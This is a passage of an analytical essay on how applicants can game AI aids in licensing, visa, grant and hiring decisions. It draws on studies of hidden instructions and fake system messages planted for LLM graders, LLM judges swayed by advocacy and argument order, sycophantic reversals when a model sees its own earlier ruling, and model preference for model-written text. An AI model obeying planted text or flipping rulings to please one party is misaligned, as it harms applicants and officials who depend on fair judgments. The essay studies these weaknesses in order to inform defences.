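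An agency might not be using one of the best models, though. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which answer fixed questions with a probability instead of writing text, and cost much less to run. The note reversed between 0% and 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of them and between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. Jev 1.14's reversal rate fell from 23.3% to 4.9% when it answered a checklist about each text instead of choosing between two. But for DReX-Max, which the note had not affected at all, the checklist raised the success rate of a fake system message from 5.1% to 21.7%. An agency that buys a decision model can't rely on test results for a different model, or even for the same model with different questions.

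### Why an invented fact can outlast the defences

Suppose Ana Prado is applying for a bar licence. She could hide an instruction in her application telling the AI to approve her, or a line falsely saying that her terrace has a noise certificate.

If the office tells its model to treat every application as data, a hidden instruction may stop working. This does not affect a false certificate, which is already data that the model is supposed to use. Software that sorts an application into fields before scoring it probably drops the instruction, because no field fits it, but keeps the certificate under "certificates". Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why applicants prefer hidden skills to commands, though they did not test it.

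The best models in Subramanian's study show the same weakness. In another test, the worse answer included a made-up reference to a book or web page. This changed 27% to 33% of the verdicts from Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, although these models had almost entirely ignored the note to the grader. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the test with made-up references used different questions and counted any change of verdict. Still, the warning covered claims about grading, which do not include references to books or web pages.

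Comparing the extracted text with the visible page would catch both of Prado's tricks, since both are hidden. Her next step would be to print the certificate in ordinary type, which the comparison would not flag. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a defence for résumé screening, leaves visible false claims out of scope because it treats them as a problem of truthfulness, not injection. In Barach's own test, which used 104 synthetic documents and a simulated screener instead of a real LLM, all the planted text that escaped detection had been left visible by the attacker.

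Printing the lie is riskier for Prado, though. The official can now read it and ask for the certificate, and in a two-party proceeding the neighbours can point out that the certificate doesn't exist. She has also signed a document containing a false statement, and she can't blame a template for a line she must have read. The defences against hidden text therefore don't stop her from inventing facts, but they move the invention into visible text, where people can check it. Whether anyone checks depends on how much time the official has.

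### Visas, grants, benefits and tenders

Chen named visa applications as one of the areas at risk, and the mechanism is the same wherever an applicant writes a file that an AI scores. Most of the research has covered other areas. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 earlier surveys on LLMs as graders. Several focused on software engineering or healthcare, and none on courts or public agencies. Some, but not all, of the hiring results should carry over to these settings.

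Cheating gives applicants less advantage when many of them do it only if the number of places is fixed. Grants and tenders meet this condition because the budget is limited and an agency has to rank the applications. They may also be close to the case in which one planted sentence helped most, since applications near the cut-off are often of similar quality. A tender with more bidders should be somewhat safer. Li and colleagues found that, with the older model OpenChat-3.5, a poor answer with planted text won much less often against two rivals than against one.

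Visas, benefits and licences like Prado's are different, because the office compares each file with a standard, and approving one applicant normally doesn't take a place from another. A trick that works therefore works for everyone who uses it. The office would notice only after it had approved too many undeserving applicants, and might then raise the standard for everybody.

How well hidden text works probably also depends on the kind of judgment the model makes. In Li and colleagues' tests, planted text worked best when the model assessed summaries of text or code, with average failure rates of 69.6% and 74.0%. It worked worst on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, at about 30%. Judging a research proposal or an asylum seeker's account is more like assessing a summary, while applying an income limit is more like the logic and factual tasks. A benefits agency can also check a stated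 income against tax records, which makes an invented figure much less useful, whereas a visa officer may have no way to check a job in another country.

The 1% rate is the least safe figure to apply to visa and benefits applications. Individuals probably hide text in these less often than in job applications, because someone caught deceiving a visa or benefits office may lose much more than one job opportunity. But many people pay a consultant to prepare such applications, and a consultant who reuses a template could put the same hidden passage into hundreds of them without the applicants' knowledge. An office that finds identical hidden text in fifty applications should first check who prepared them.

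Agencies can estimate how common hidden text is in their own applications. Zhang and colleagues have published the code for their cheaper detector, which by their calculation takes about 75 hours and $20 to process some 200,000 résumés.

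## Arguments written to persuade the model

Unlike hidden text or an invented certificate, an argument written to suit the model leaves nothing for an official to find. Suppose the residents upstairs object to Ana Prado's licence, and her consultant runs six drafts of her reply through a popular LLM and files the one the model rates most convincing. Every fact in the reply is true and the official can read every word, so it is hard to say what Prado has done wrong.

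A hearing is pointless if the decider has already made up their mind, so deciders have to be open to persuasion. But they should not simply side with the better advocate, whatever the merits. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes this as a tension in the judge's role, since it is bad judging either to never give way to a good argument or to agree with whatever argument came last. Hidden instructions don't raise this problem, because no decider should be open to them at all. Visible persuasion is welcome up to a point that nobody can locate exactly.

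An argument seems to game a model to the extent that it sways the model more than it would sway a careful person. Asking whether a change to the argument would still work on a careful official with plenty of time doesn't help much, because a clearer argument would work there too. To measure the extra effect on the model, researchers first need to know its persuadability, which is how much its ruling depends on who argued the case when the facts are held fixed.

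### Four advocates and twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis wanted questions without an agreed answer, because a competent decider should get an easy question right whatever the parties say. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. An LLM condensed each case to three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

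GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to be as convincing as possible while staying honest about the facts. The advocates saw only the facts and the legal question for half of the arguments, and also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments for the other half. Each advocate wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

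The judges were 20 set-ups of other LLMs and of the same ones, some with more step-by-step reasoning than others. A judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and named a winner. Chance decided which advocate argued which side. A judge that looked only at the case would therefore let each advocate win about half the time, and persuadability is the distance from half:

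|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates who met in n trials. If one wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25, which is halfway up the scale of 0 to 0.5. On the same facts and law, a party would then have an average chance of winning of 75% with the better advocate and 25% with the worse one.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest (usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o), scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, or win rates from 63% to just over 90%. Chance accounts for a little of this, because the formula ignores the direction of a difference, so a judge that picked winners at random would still score about 0.04 over 100 trials. But every judge scored significantly above chance.

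The advocates differed only in which LLM wrote the argument. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.1 from 2025, so a party could move from the weak side of this experiment to the strong side cheaply by using a newer model. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) asks how courts can stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't. The win rates suggest that the advantage could be large, at least on questions that divide appeal judges. The experiment left out ordinary questions, so the size of the advantage there is unknown.

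### Which side goes first

A low score can mean that a judge forms its own view and keeps to it, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score in the study when run with minimal reasoning, so on this measure it looked like the most independent judge.

Suttle and Lillis then reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The order has no legal significance, yet between 11% and 58% of rulings changed. The highest rate was for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, and it exceeded the 50% expected if rulings were made by coin flip.

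Of the 20 judges, three consistently favored the party that came first and five the party that came second. Mistral Small, an open model, ruled for the first party in only 35% of trials.

Some of the changes are ordinary randomness. When Suttle and Lillis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro no arguments, it returned its usual answer about 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs can disagree in up to 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the 11% of its rulings that changed with the order are no evidence that order matters to it. The evidence is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the larger of its two reasoning budgets, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows for at most 6% disagreement, but 18% of its rulings changed with the order. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has a significant effect on model outputs, but their figures support this better for some models than for others. A losing party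 may object equally to a ruling that depended on order and one that depended on chance.

Parties usually can't choose which side's text comes first, because whoever builds the tool decides that. They do control the order of material within their own file, but there is less research on the effect of that order. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), LLMs played the judge, plaintiff and defendant in 30 real Chinese civil cases, and an LLM scored how close each simulated judgment came to the real one. Changing the order of the evidence lowered the average score from 5.47 to 5.09.

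Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of making one side a stronger advocate. A stronger plaintiff raised the score for the quality of the judgment to 5.82, and a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. They think a clear plaintiff helps because the claims and remedies are then easier to follow. If so, this is a case of honest advocacy improving a decision. The scores do not measure which side won more often. Another weakness is that the same model, Kimi-K2.5, both played the judge and marked the results.

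### When nobody answers

In most licence, patent and visa proceedings, the model receives arguments from only one side. Suttle and Lillis tested this with the same cases. They first had each judge decide without any arguments, then gave it a single argument, written by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. In one version, the judge received the case and the argument without its earlier ruling. In the other, it received the case, its earlier ruling and then the argument.

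The table shows seven of the 20 set-ups. The first column comes from the trials where the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Ruling changed when order reversed | Ruling changed by one-sided argument | Same, with its earlier ruling shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
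| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

When the judge saw the case afresh, 12 of the 20 set-ups changed their answer in at least 70% of trials. GPT-5-nano had seemed independent when two advocates argued, but a single advocate persuaded it 82% of the time. It probably scored low in the two-party trials because it could not weigh the arguments, so its choices were close to random.

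The large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were much steadier, changing their answer in 7% to 19% of trials. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell in between. The large open models in the study, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, changed their answer in 74% to 93% of trials. This is a problem for public bodies because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, organisations that deploy legal decision tools are likely to prefer open models for security reasons.

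As the last column shows, the Claude models gave way far more often when they could see their own earlier ruling, 55% to 66% of the time for Sonnet and more for Haiku. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user, which developers accidentally encourage when they train models to be helpful. The tendency has more effect in an exchange with one party, because when two parties argue there is no single user to agree with.

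Applying these trials to applications that nobody opposes requires an inference, but a small one. If Prado's licence raises a question on which reasonable officials could differ, and the city's aid runs on one of the weaker models, a well-written argument may be enough to decide the aid's answer. The same could happen if the aid drafts a refusal, Prado sends a letter asking the office to reconsider, and an official pastes it into the same conversation, which recreates the set-up in the last column. No opponent reads the letter, so the office may never learn that the answer changed.

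Three things limit how far these results generalise. The cases were deliberately hard, and a model's answer to a clear-cut question should be harder to change. The arguments always came from the most persuasive of the four advocates. The models had to name a winner, while most decision aids summarise or draft, and an official can still disagree with a draft. I expect the effect to be smaller in an ordinary licensing office than in the table, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

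### What the models found persuasive

It matters whether the models responded to better legal points or to better prose, because a point the decider had overlooked improves the decision, while more fluent wording adds no information.

Suttle and Lillis looked for the difference in two ways. First, they made an LLM advocate argue against itself, with one version having seen the real lawyers' arguments and the other only the facts. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, though its win rates ranged only from 51% to 68%. Seeing the lawyers' arguments helped the weaker advocate, GPT-4o, more. Second, they compared US and Irish cases. LLMs probably know more US law than Irish law, so if the legal content of an argument matters, advocates should make more difference in the US cases, where the judge can recognise a good point. Advocates did make more difference in the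 US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but with only five cases from each country, the gap may come from the cases themselves.

So content matters, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The comparison with people suggests that other factors matter too. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the model judges did. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o's last, as the model judges consistently did. The models were apparently responding to something that the graduates didn't notice or didn't value.

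The graduates' judgments are an unreliable benchmark, however. They agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by chance.

The number of arguments also mattered, but its effect varied by model. All four Qwen set-ups and one set-up of GPT-5-nano significantly favoured the side that made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning favoured the side that made fewer. A party would therefore need to know which model the office runs to predict whether padding its brief would help or hurt.

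Submissions that rested mainly on the wording of the law also did better than those that rested mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn against treating this as advice. Lawyers often turn to the purpose of a law when its wording is against them, so purpose arguments may do worse because lawyers use them in weaker cases. Still, GPT-5.1, the best advocate, relied on purpose much less often than the other three.

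Suttle and Lillis did not test their arguments on judges or senior lawyers, which they name as future work, so there is no human baseline for these results. Human decisions can also depend on advocacy and on irrelevant factors. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) cites research suggesting that judges may see people without a lawyer as less competent and give them worse outcomes. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites a finding that favourable decisions fell by 6.55% when the temperature rose by 10°F. An LLM that lets the better advocate win 60% of hard cases might be better or worse than a human judge. Suttle and Lillis see the question of how much persuadability is too much as a political one about how the justice system should treat its less able users.

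### Sympathy

Evidence suggests that presenting a likeable client, a familiar way to persuade human judges, works poorly on LLMs. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The four versions of the file varied whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, and whether an earlier ruling pointed towards upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

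When a remorseful defendant was paired with a precedent that supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. When Posner and Saran told the model that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, it acknowledged the defendant's later work for reconciliation but set it aside.

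GPT-4o's answers did vary with the defendant's character when it was asked, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the human judges, but by their description the model agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, whereas the judges leaned the other way. Either way, a small change in the office's instructions made an irrelevant fact matter, and the parties would have no way of knowing.

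Newer models gave mixed results. Of eight set-ups that read the full documents, three favoured the sympathetic defendant, one favoured the unsympathetic one and four showed no effect. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, showed no effect at either setting.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested still newer models as simulated jurors. An LLM wrote 500 disputed US criminal cases, which a practising lawyer checked. It also wrote a courtroom statement for each defendant that expressed remorse, offered a justification or asked for sympathy. Twenty models gave verdicts with and without the statement. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. The statement made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it led to a lighter verdict in 8% of cases and a heavier one in 14%. With GPT-5.5, lighter and heavier verdicts each occurred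 in about 9% of cases, which may be little more than random variation. Gemini 3 Flash was the most receptive, with 15% lighter and 5% heavier.

LLMs may be easier to persuade outside law. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques, drawn from Aristotle's appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, on LLMs that grade answers. The techniques biased the grades, and changing the instructions removed only part of the effect. Reviewing grant applications may be closer to grading than to applying a precedent, so an applicant's tone could matter more there than in court.

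### Framing a dispute to fit a rule

A decider that ignores sympathy and follows rules sounds hard to game. But a party can still influence which rule seems to apply.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, replicated a second experiment, which involved 61 US federal judges and an ordinary car accident. A passenger sued the friend who had been driving, and a court put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The only question was which state's law to apply. Some judges had to use a Wyoming rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to use a South Dakota standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both people lived.

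GPT-5 reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and the human judges did so in 52% of cases. Neither GPT-5's answers nor the judges' depended on which party was more sympathetic. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since only 31% of them applied it, while the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older models scored lower, down to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, but none showed a sympathy effect.

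Posner and Saran doubt that all the human departures were errors. The South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh several connections to each state, so a judge who chose the place of the accident may have been using the discretion it allows. On that reading, it is odd that GPT-5 gave the textbook answer all 100 times, as if the flexible standard were a rule.

The files contained briefs from both sides, and the brief against the textbook answer never persuaded GPT-5. This result is consistent with the findings of Suttle and Lillis if the kind of question explains the difference. The strongest models seem to resist argument where the law is clear and to follow the better advocate more often where judges disagree. But the two studies used different models and materials, and no experiment has tested the same model on both kinds of question.

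The following account of how a party could game the model is inference. Suppose the city lets restaurants open until two in the morning, but lets entertainment venues do so only if they cause "no undue disturbance". Prado's bar has a jazz trio on Fridays. A human official might consider how loud the trio is, whichever category the bar falls into. A rule-bound model is likely to settle the category first, and if it chooses "restaurant", it may never consider the noise. The model picks the category from a description Prado wrote, so she can influence the choice without lying, by opening with the kitchen and mentioning the trio on page four. Patent applicants used the same tactic to influence which queue their applications entered when they described payment software as messaging software. Here it is applied to a legal argument.

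None of these experiments varied how a party framed the same facts, so they don't show how much Prado would gain. The accident case does show that a model can follow a fixed pattern. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived. The designers counted that choice as right under the South Dakota standard, but it was wrong under the Wyoming rule. A party whose case happened to fit that pattern would have won regardless of the law.

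*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related argument but does not measure the effect. Courts often have to decide what a contested word covers, such as whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park. An LLM that gives one answer presents a choice between readings as though it were a fact, and omits the other readings. A party that supplies the question has some influence over which reading the LLM gives. In a two-party proceeding the other side can raise an omitted reading, but in Prado's case the official has to think of it.

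Parties can also practise their arguments on a model. According to Wu, some lawyers have begun to run mock trials in front of LLM juries and rework their statements afterwards. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's study wrote each argument once, without knowing which model would judge it or how earlier versions had done. A party that can test thirty drafts on the model the office uses should do better than they did, though this is again inference. The chains are again better placed to do this than Prado.

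## Applications and comments written by AI

Practising an argument on the office's own model takes some skill, but anyone can ask an LLM for a polished draft. In ten minutes, an LLM can write a noise policy, a security plan and a covering letter for Ana Prado, or for an owner who doesn't intend to control the noise. The aid may score these documents higher for their style alone. Good writing is also no longer a sign of a careful applicant, and staff can receive more submissions than they are able to read.

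### Whether a model favours its own writing

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before LLMs were common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had several LLMs write a replacement, within a set length range, from the remaining text. They then showed a model its own summary and the human one for the same person and asked which was stronger.

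Their measure is how often the model picks its own text minus how often it picks the other. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and word choice, the five larger models scored between 67% and 82%. The two rates add up to 100%, so GPT-4o's score of 82% means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. Mistral-7B scored 28%, and the smallest model showed no preference for its own text.

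To test whether the models chose their own summaries only because those were better, Xu and colleagues hired 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The models still chose their own summaries when the people preferred the human ones. In a simulated shortlist with four places for ten résumés, candidates with a summary written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to get a place, depending on the occupation.

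That result doesn't show that a model recognises its own work. When the rival summary came from another LLM, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's text to its own, and with human judgments as the benchmark, no model significantly favoured itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined the same question using data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human and LLM descriptions of products, research papers and films. Models picked their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, which is indistinguishable from zero. A gap of five points would almost certainly have shown up. Instead, the models seem to share a taste for LLM prose. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human versions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

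Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of the same models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When the scoring model also had the CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. In the worst case, the strong candidates used a small free model and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, and about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their place as a result. Ordinary variation in the scores displaced about two more. The study included no human-written letters, so it can't confirm or refute the much larger gap that Xu and colleagues found between LLM and human text.

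Two other recent studies disagree about whether AI judges favor their own output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference across ten models once the researchers controlled for quality and for how strictly each model marked. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports self-preference in every model that graded medical answers. The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement, because a model that marks strictly can give its own answers low scores and still rank them first. One GPT model in the medical study scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges scored them, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

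Which LLM Prado used probably matters little to a licensing office, as long as the office's AI aid has the rest of her file. Whether she used one at all may matter more, but the evidence for that comes from 2024 models that were given a single paragraph.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3. Letting two very small models outvote the main one cut it to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3. The second remedy is less impressive than it looks, because replacing the small models with two coin flips would have halved the bias, along with any preference the main model had for the better file.

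### When good writing stops being a sign

Suppose 100 bar owners apply for a late licence, and 50 of them are careful owners who would run a quiet bar. Before LLMs, 40 of the careful owners and 10 of the careless ones wrote a clear security plan, so an owner with a clear plan had an 80% chance of being careful. Once all 100 use LLMs to write a clear plan, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any applicant, and the plan no longer helps the official identify careful owners.

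Economists call a claim that costs nothing to make "cheap talk". In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright study whether AI moves claims in entrepreneurship and hiring closer to cheap talk. Pagan and colleagues cite a related estimate from Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which uses a simulated market built on data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In the simulation, employers hire high-ability workers 19% less often when written applications completely lose their value as a signal.

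A second study of the same platform, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), found that AI-written cover letters were less informative to employers, who responded by giving more weight to workers' past jobs on the site. Overall hiring rates and wages did not change measurably. Both studies can be right, because the number of hires can stay the same while different people get the jobs. Good newcomers lose out. If the licensing office reacts in the same way and relies more on inspection records, the chain, with two hundred of them, would have an advantage over Prado, who has never run a bar and has none.

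The signal has not vanished completely. Most workers sent the AI draft almost unchanged, but when the same worker spent longer editing, the application succeeded more often. (Workers may also edit more when the job suits them.)

The 10 careful owners who used to write poor plans benefit. The official could easily have mistaken them for careless owners, but their plans are now as clear as anyone's.

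### Rewriting every submission

If applicants have unequal access to good LLMs, the decision-maker can give everyone the same one. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) analyzed this approach for hiring in *Two Tickets are Better than One*. They found that an LLM's first rewrite improves a résumé considerably, while a second rewrite hardly improves it at all. In their model, a rewrite replaces the résumé's entire style and leaves the facts unchanged.

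The scheme, applied to licences, has five steps:

1. The office fixes a scoring method, a cut-off and an LLM of its own, and keeps the first two secret.
2. The applicant submits either the original file or an LLM's rewrite of it, whichever would score higher.
3. The office's LLM rewrites whatever arrives.
4. The office scores both versions and keeps the higher score.
5. It approves the application if that score reaches the cut-off.

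Each applicant gets two chances, one from its own LLM's rewrite and one from the office's. Suppose Prado's file and a chain's file are equally good and both fall just short as originally written. The chain's expensive LLM lifts its file over the cut-off 60% of the time, and Prado's free one does so 20% of the time. The office's LLM succeeds half the time with either file. An applicant now fails only if both rewrites fail, so the chain's chance of passing rises from 60% to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, and Prado's rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 20.

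Cohen and colleagues prove that the extra rewrite never widens the gap between the two groups and never lowers the share of deserving applicants who get through in either. The proof assumes that the office sets a cut-off that keeps out every undeserving applicant both before and after the extra rewrite. The office can ensure that the cut-off still works after the rewrite by choosing an LLM no better than the best one applicants use. A stronger LLM might lift some undeserving applicants above the cut-off, and the office would then have to raise it for everyone.

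They also prove that repeating the rewrite many times makes the result independent of which LLM the applicant had. But the groups end up equal because anyone who could pass by luck eventually does. A file with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a 99.5% chance of passing at least once in 50 attempts. The proof also requires the office's LLM to be at least as good as the best LLM any applicant used, so both guarantees apply only if the two LLMs are equally good.

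Cohen and colleagues tested the two-ticket version on 520 real résumés. Both the employer and the better-off group used GPT-4o, and the employer accepted as few unqualified people as possible.

| Job and the other group's LLM | Qualified people accepted, without and with the second ticket | Gap between the groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager, none | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
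| Project manager, GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |
| Designer, none | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| Designer, GPT-4o-mini | 33% → 36% | 0 → 1 |

The scheme helped most when the other group had no LLM. It still rejected most qualified applicants, partly because the scoring software only compared words in the résumé with words in the job advertisement.

A court or agency would face problems that an employer doesn't. An LLM can add a fact while it tidies the prose. Cohen and colleagues told theirs not to, but they checked only some of the outputs by hand. If the office's rewrite added a second doorman for Prado, nobody would be sure whose statement that was. In a two-party proceeding, the office would also have to rewrite both sides' submissions, and a losing party could fairly complain that the decider had improved the opponent's case.

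### Twenty thousand emails

In June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing rules meant to phase out gas appliances, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against them. The district regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to deliver the emails. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) describes CiviClick's platform as AI-powered.

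The volume of emails made the district's staff suspicious, and its cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the senders. GovTech reports that five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. The district said this was too little to draw a conclusion, and five replies can't show what share of the 20,000 emails were false. But the three denials are a good reason to investigate further. In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked state and local prosecutors to investigate.

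It is less clear how much AI contributed. Planning Magazine writes that an AI platform "may have helped" generate the emails and that the emails swayed the vote, but the district's spokeswoman could not comment on their influence. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials flooded with seemingly fake opposition to renewable energy, but does not establish that AI wrote it.

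Inflating comment counts didn't require AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's site for comments on proposed rules, could claim the comment represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* and raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed grants rule when the true figure was about 164,000.

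Older campaigns had thousands of people send the same letter, and software can easily group identical letters. An LLM can word each letter differently, so that a campaign looks like thousands of people who thought of the same point on their own. One official would need about 17 working weeks to read 20,000 emails at two minutes each, so officials have a strong reason to use a summarising tool.

The accounts of these cases don't explain what summarising tools did with the comments, so the effect can only be inferred. A tool that lists the distinct arguments would reduce the 20,000 emails to a handful of points, and the sender would gain little from the volume. A tool that opens with "98% of comments oppose the rule" would give the campaign the result it wanted. The first design fits US rulemaking law better, because the law focuses on the substance of comments and does not require agencies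 to consider how many arrive, as Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* They add that the few comments with useful information can be hard to find when many arrive, and a summary could also leave them out. Former officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

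### Real people who use an LLM

If forty objections to Prado's licence arrive, all plainly written by an LLM, the office can't tell from the text whether one resident invented thirty-nine neighbours or forty real neighbours each asked an LLM to put their complaint into words. In the second case, all forty objections are genuine. Letters that a campaign sends in real people's names without asking them, as some allege happened in Los Angeles, should be treated like letters from invented neighbours.

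A surge in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about banks and credit agencies shows how hard it is to sort a surge into these kinds. The bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers, according to Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*. Chen (2026), writing for a small AI news site in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, instead attributes the increase to ordinary people using AI. Both explanations could be partly true, since an influencer can teach a real customer to file a complaint with ChatGPT.

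A rise in complaints is not in itself a sign of abuse. If an LLM helps a tenant with a valid claim complete a form she would once have given up on, the office gets more work because it is hearing a case it should have heard before. She no longer needs a lawyer to tell her which facts matter, and she gets some protection against a model that favors whichever side argues better. The extra work falls on officials, and other applicants wait longer if the queue grows. Wiles and Horton found that giving AI to both sides of a job market increased the number of applications without improving the matches.

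### Whether detecting AI text helps

An office could run every file through software that detects LLM writing and penalise whatever it flags. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models how writers would respond. In the model, the detector measures one trait of the text, such as how often stock LLM phrases appear, and flags anything above a threshold. Each writer decides how much of the work to give the LLM and how much effort to spend removing the trait afterwards, weighing the quality of the text against the penalty and the work of writing and cleaning up.

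They prove that a detector can make some writers use the LLM more. For example, Prado writes stiff, formal prose that the detector flags even when every word is hers. Each tenth of her application that the LLM writes raises her payoff by 5, but it also makes the text stiffer, which lowers her payoff by 6, so without a detector she writes it all herself. With a detector, she has to clean up the text no matter who wrote it. Cleaning takes a lot of work even if she wrote everything, but it removes the stiffness, and each tenth from the LLM adds only 2 to the work. She now gains 3 for every tenth the LLM writes, so she has it write everything.

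The detector can also lower quality, even when it penalises a bad trait, because some writers avoid the penalty by using the LLM less and lose what it did well, such as putting the facts in order. Both results show that such writers can exist, but the model doesn't estimate how many there are.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the trait a detector looks for rises when people get LLMs and falls once the detector is introduced. They found the same pattern in the words of research abstracts. An office that judged its detector by the number of flagged files would therefore think the detector was working, even if applicants used LLMs as much as before.

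Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research showing that detectors can also misclassify writing by people who are not native English speakers, and that paraphrasing can defeat them. In a visa office, the first error would affect a large share of applicants. Even a perfect detector would flag both the real neighbour and the invented one, because both messages were written with an LLM. The air district emailed only a few senders and got a poor response, but it was at least checking whether each person existed and had agreed to the message.

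## Shaping the data that models learn from and search

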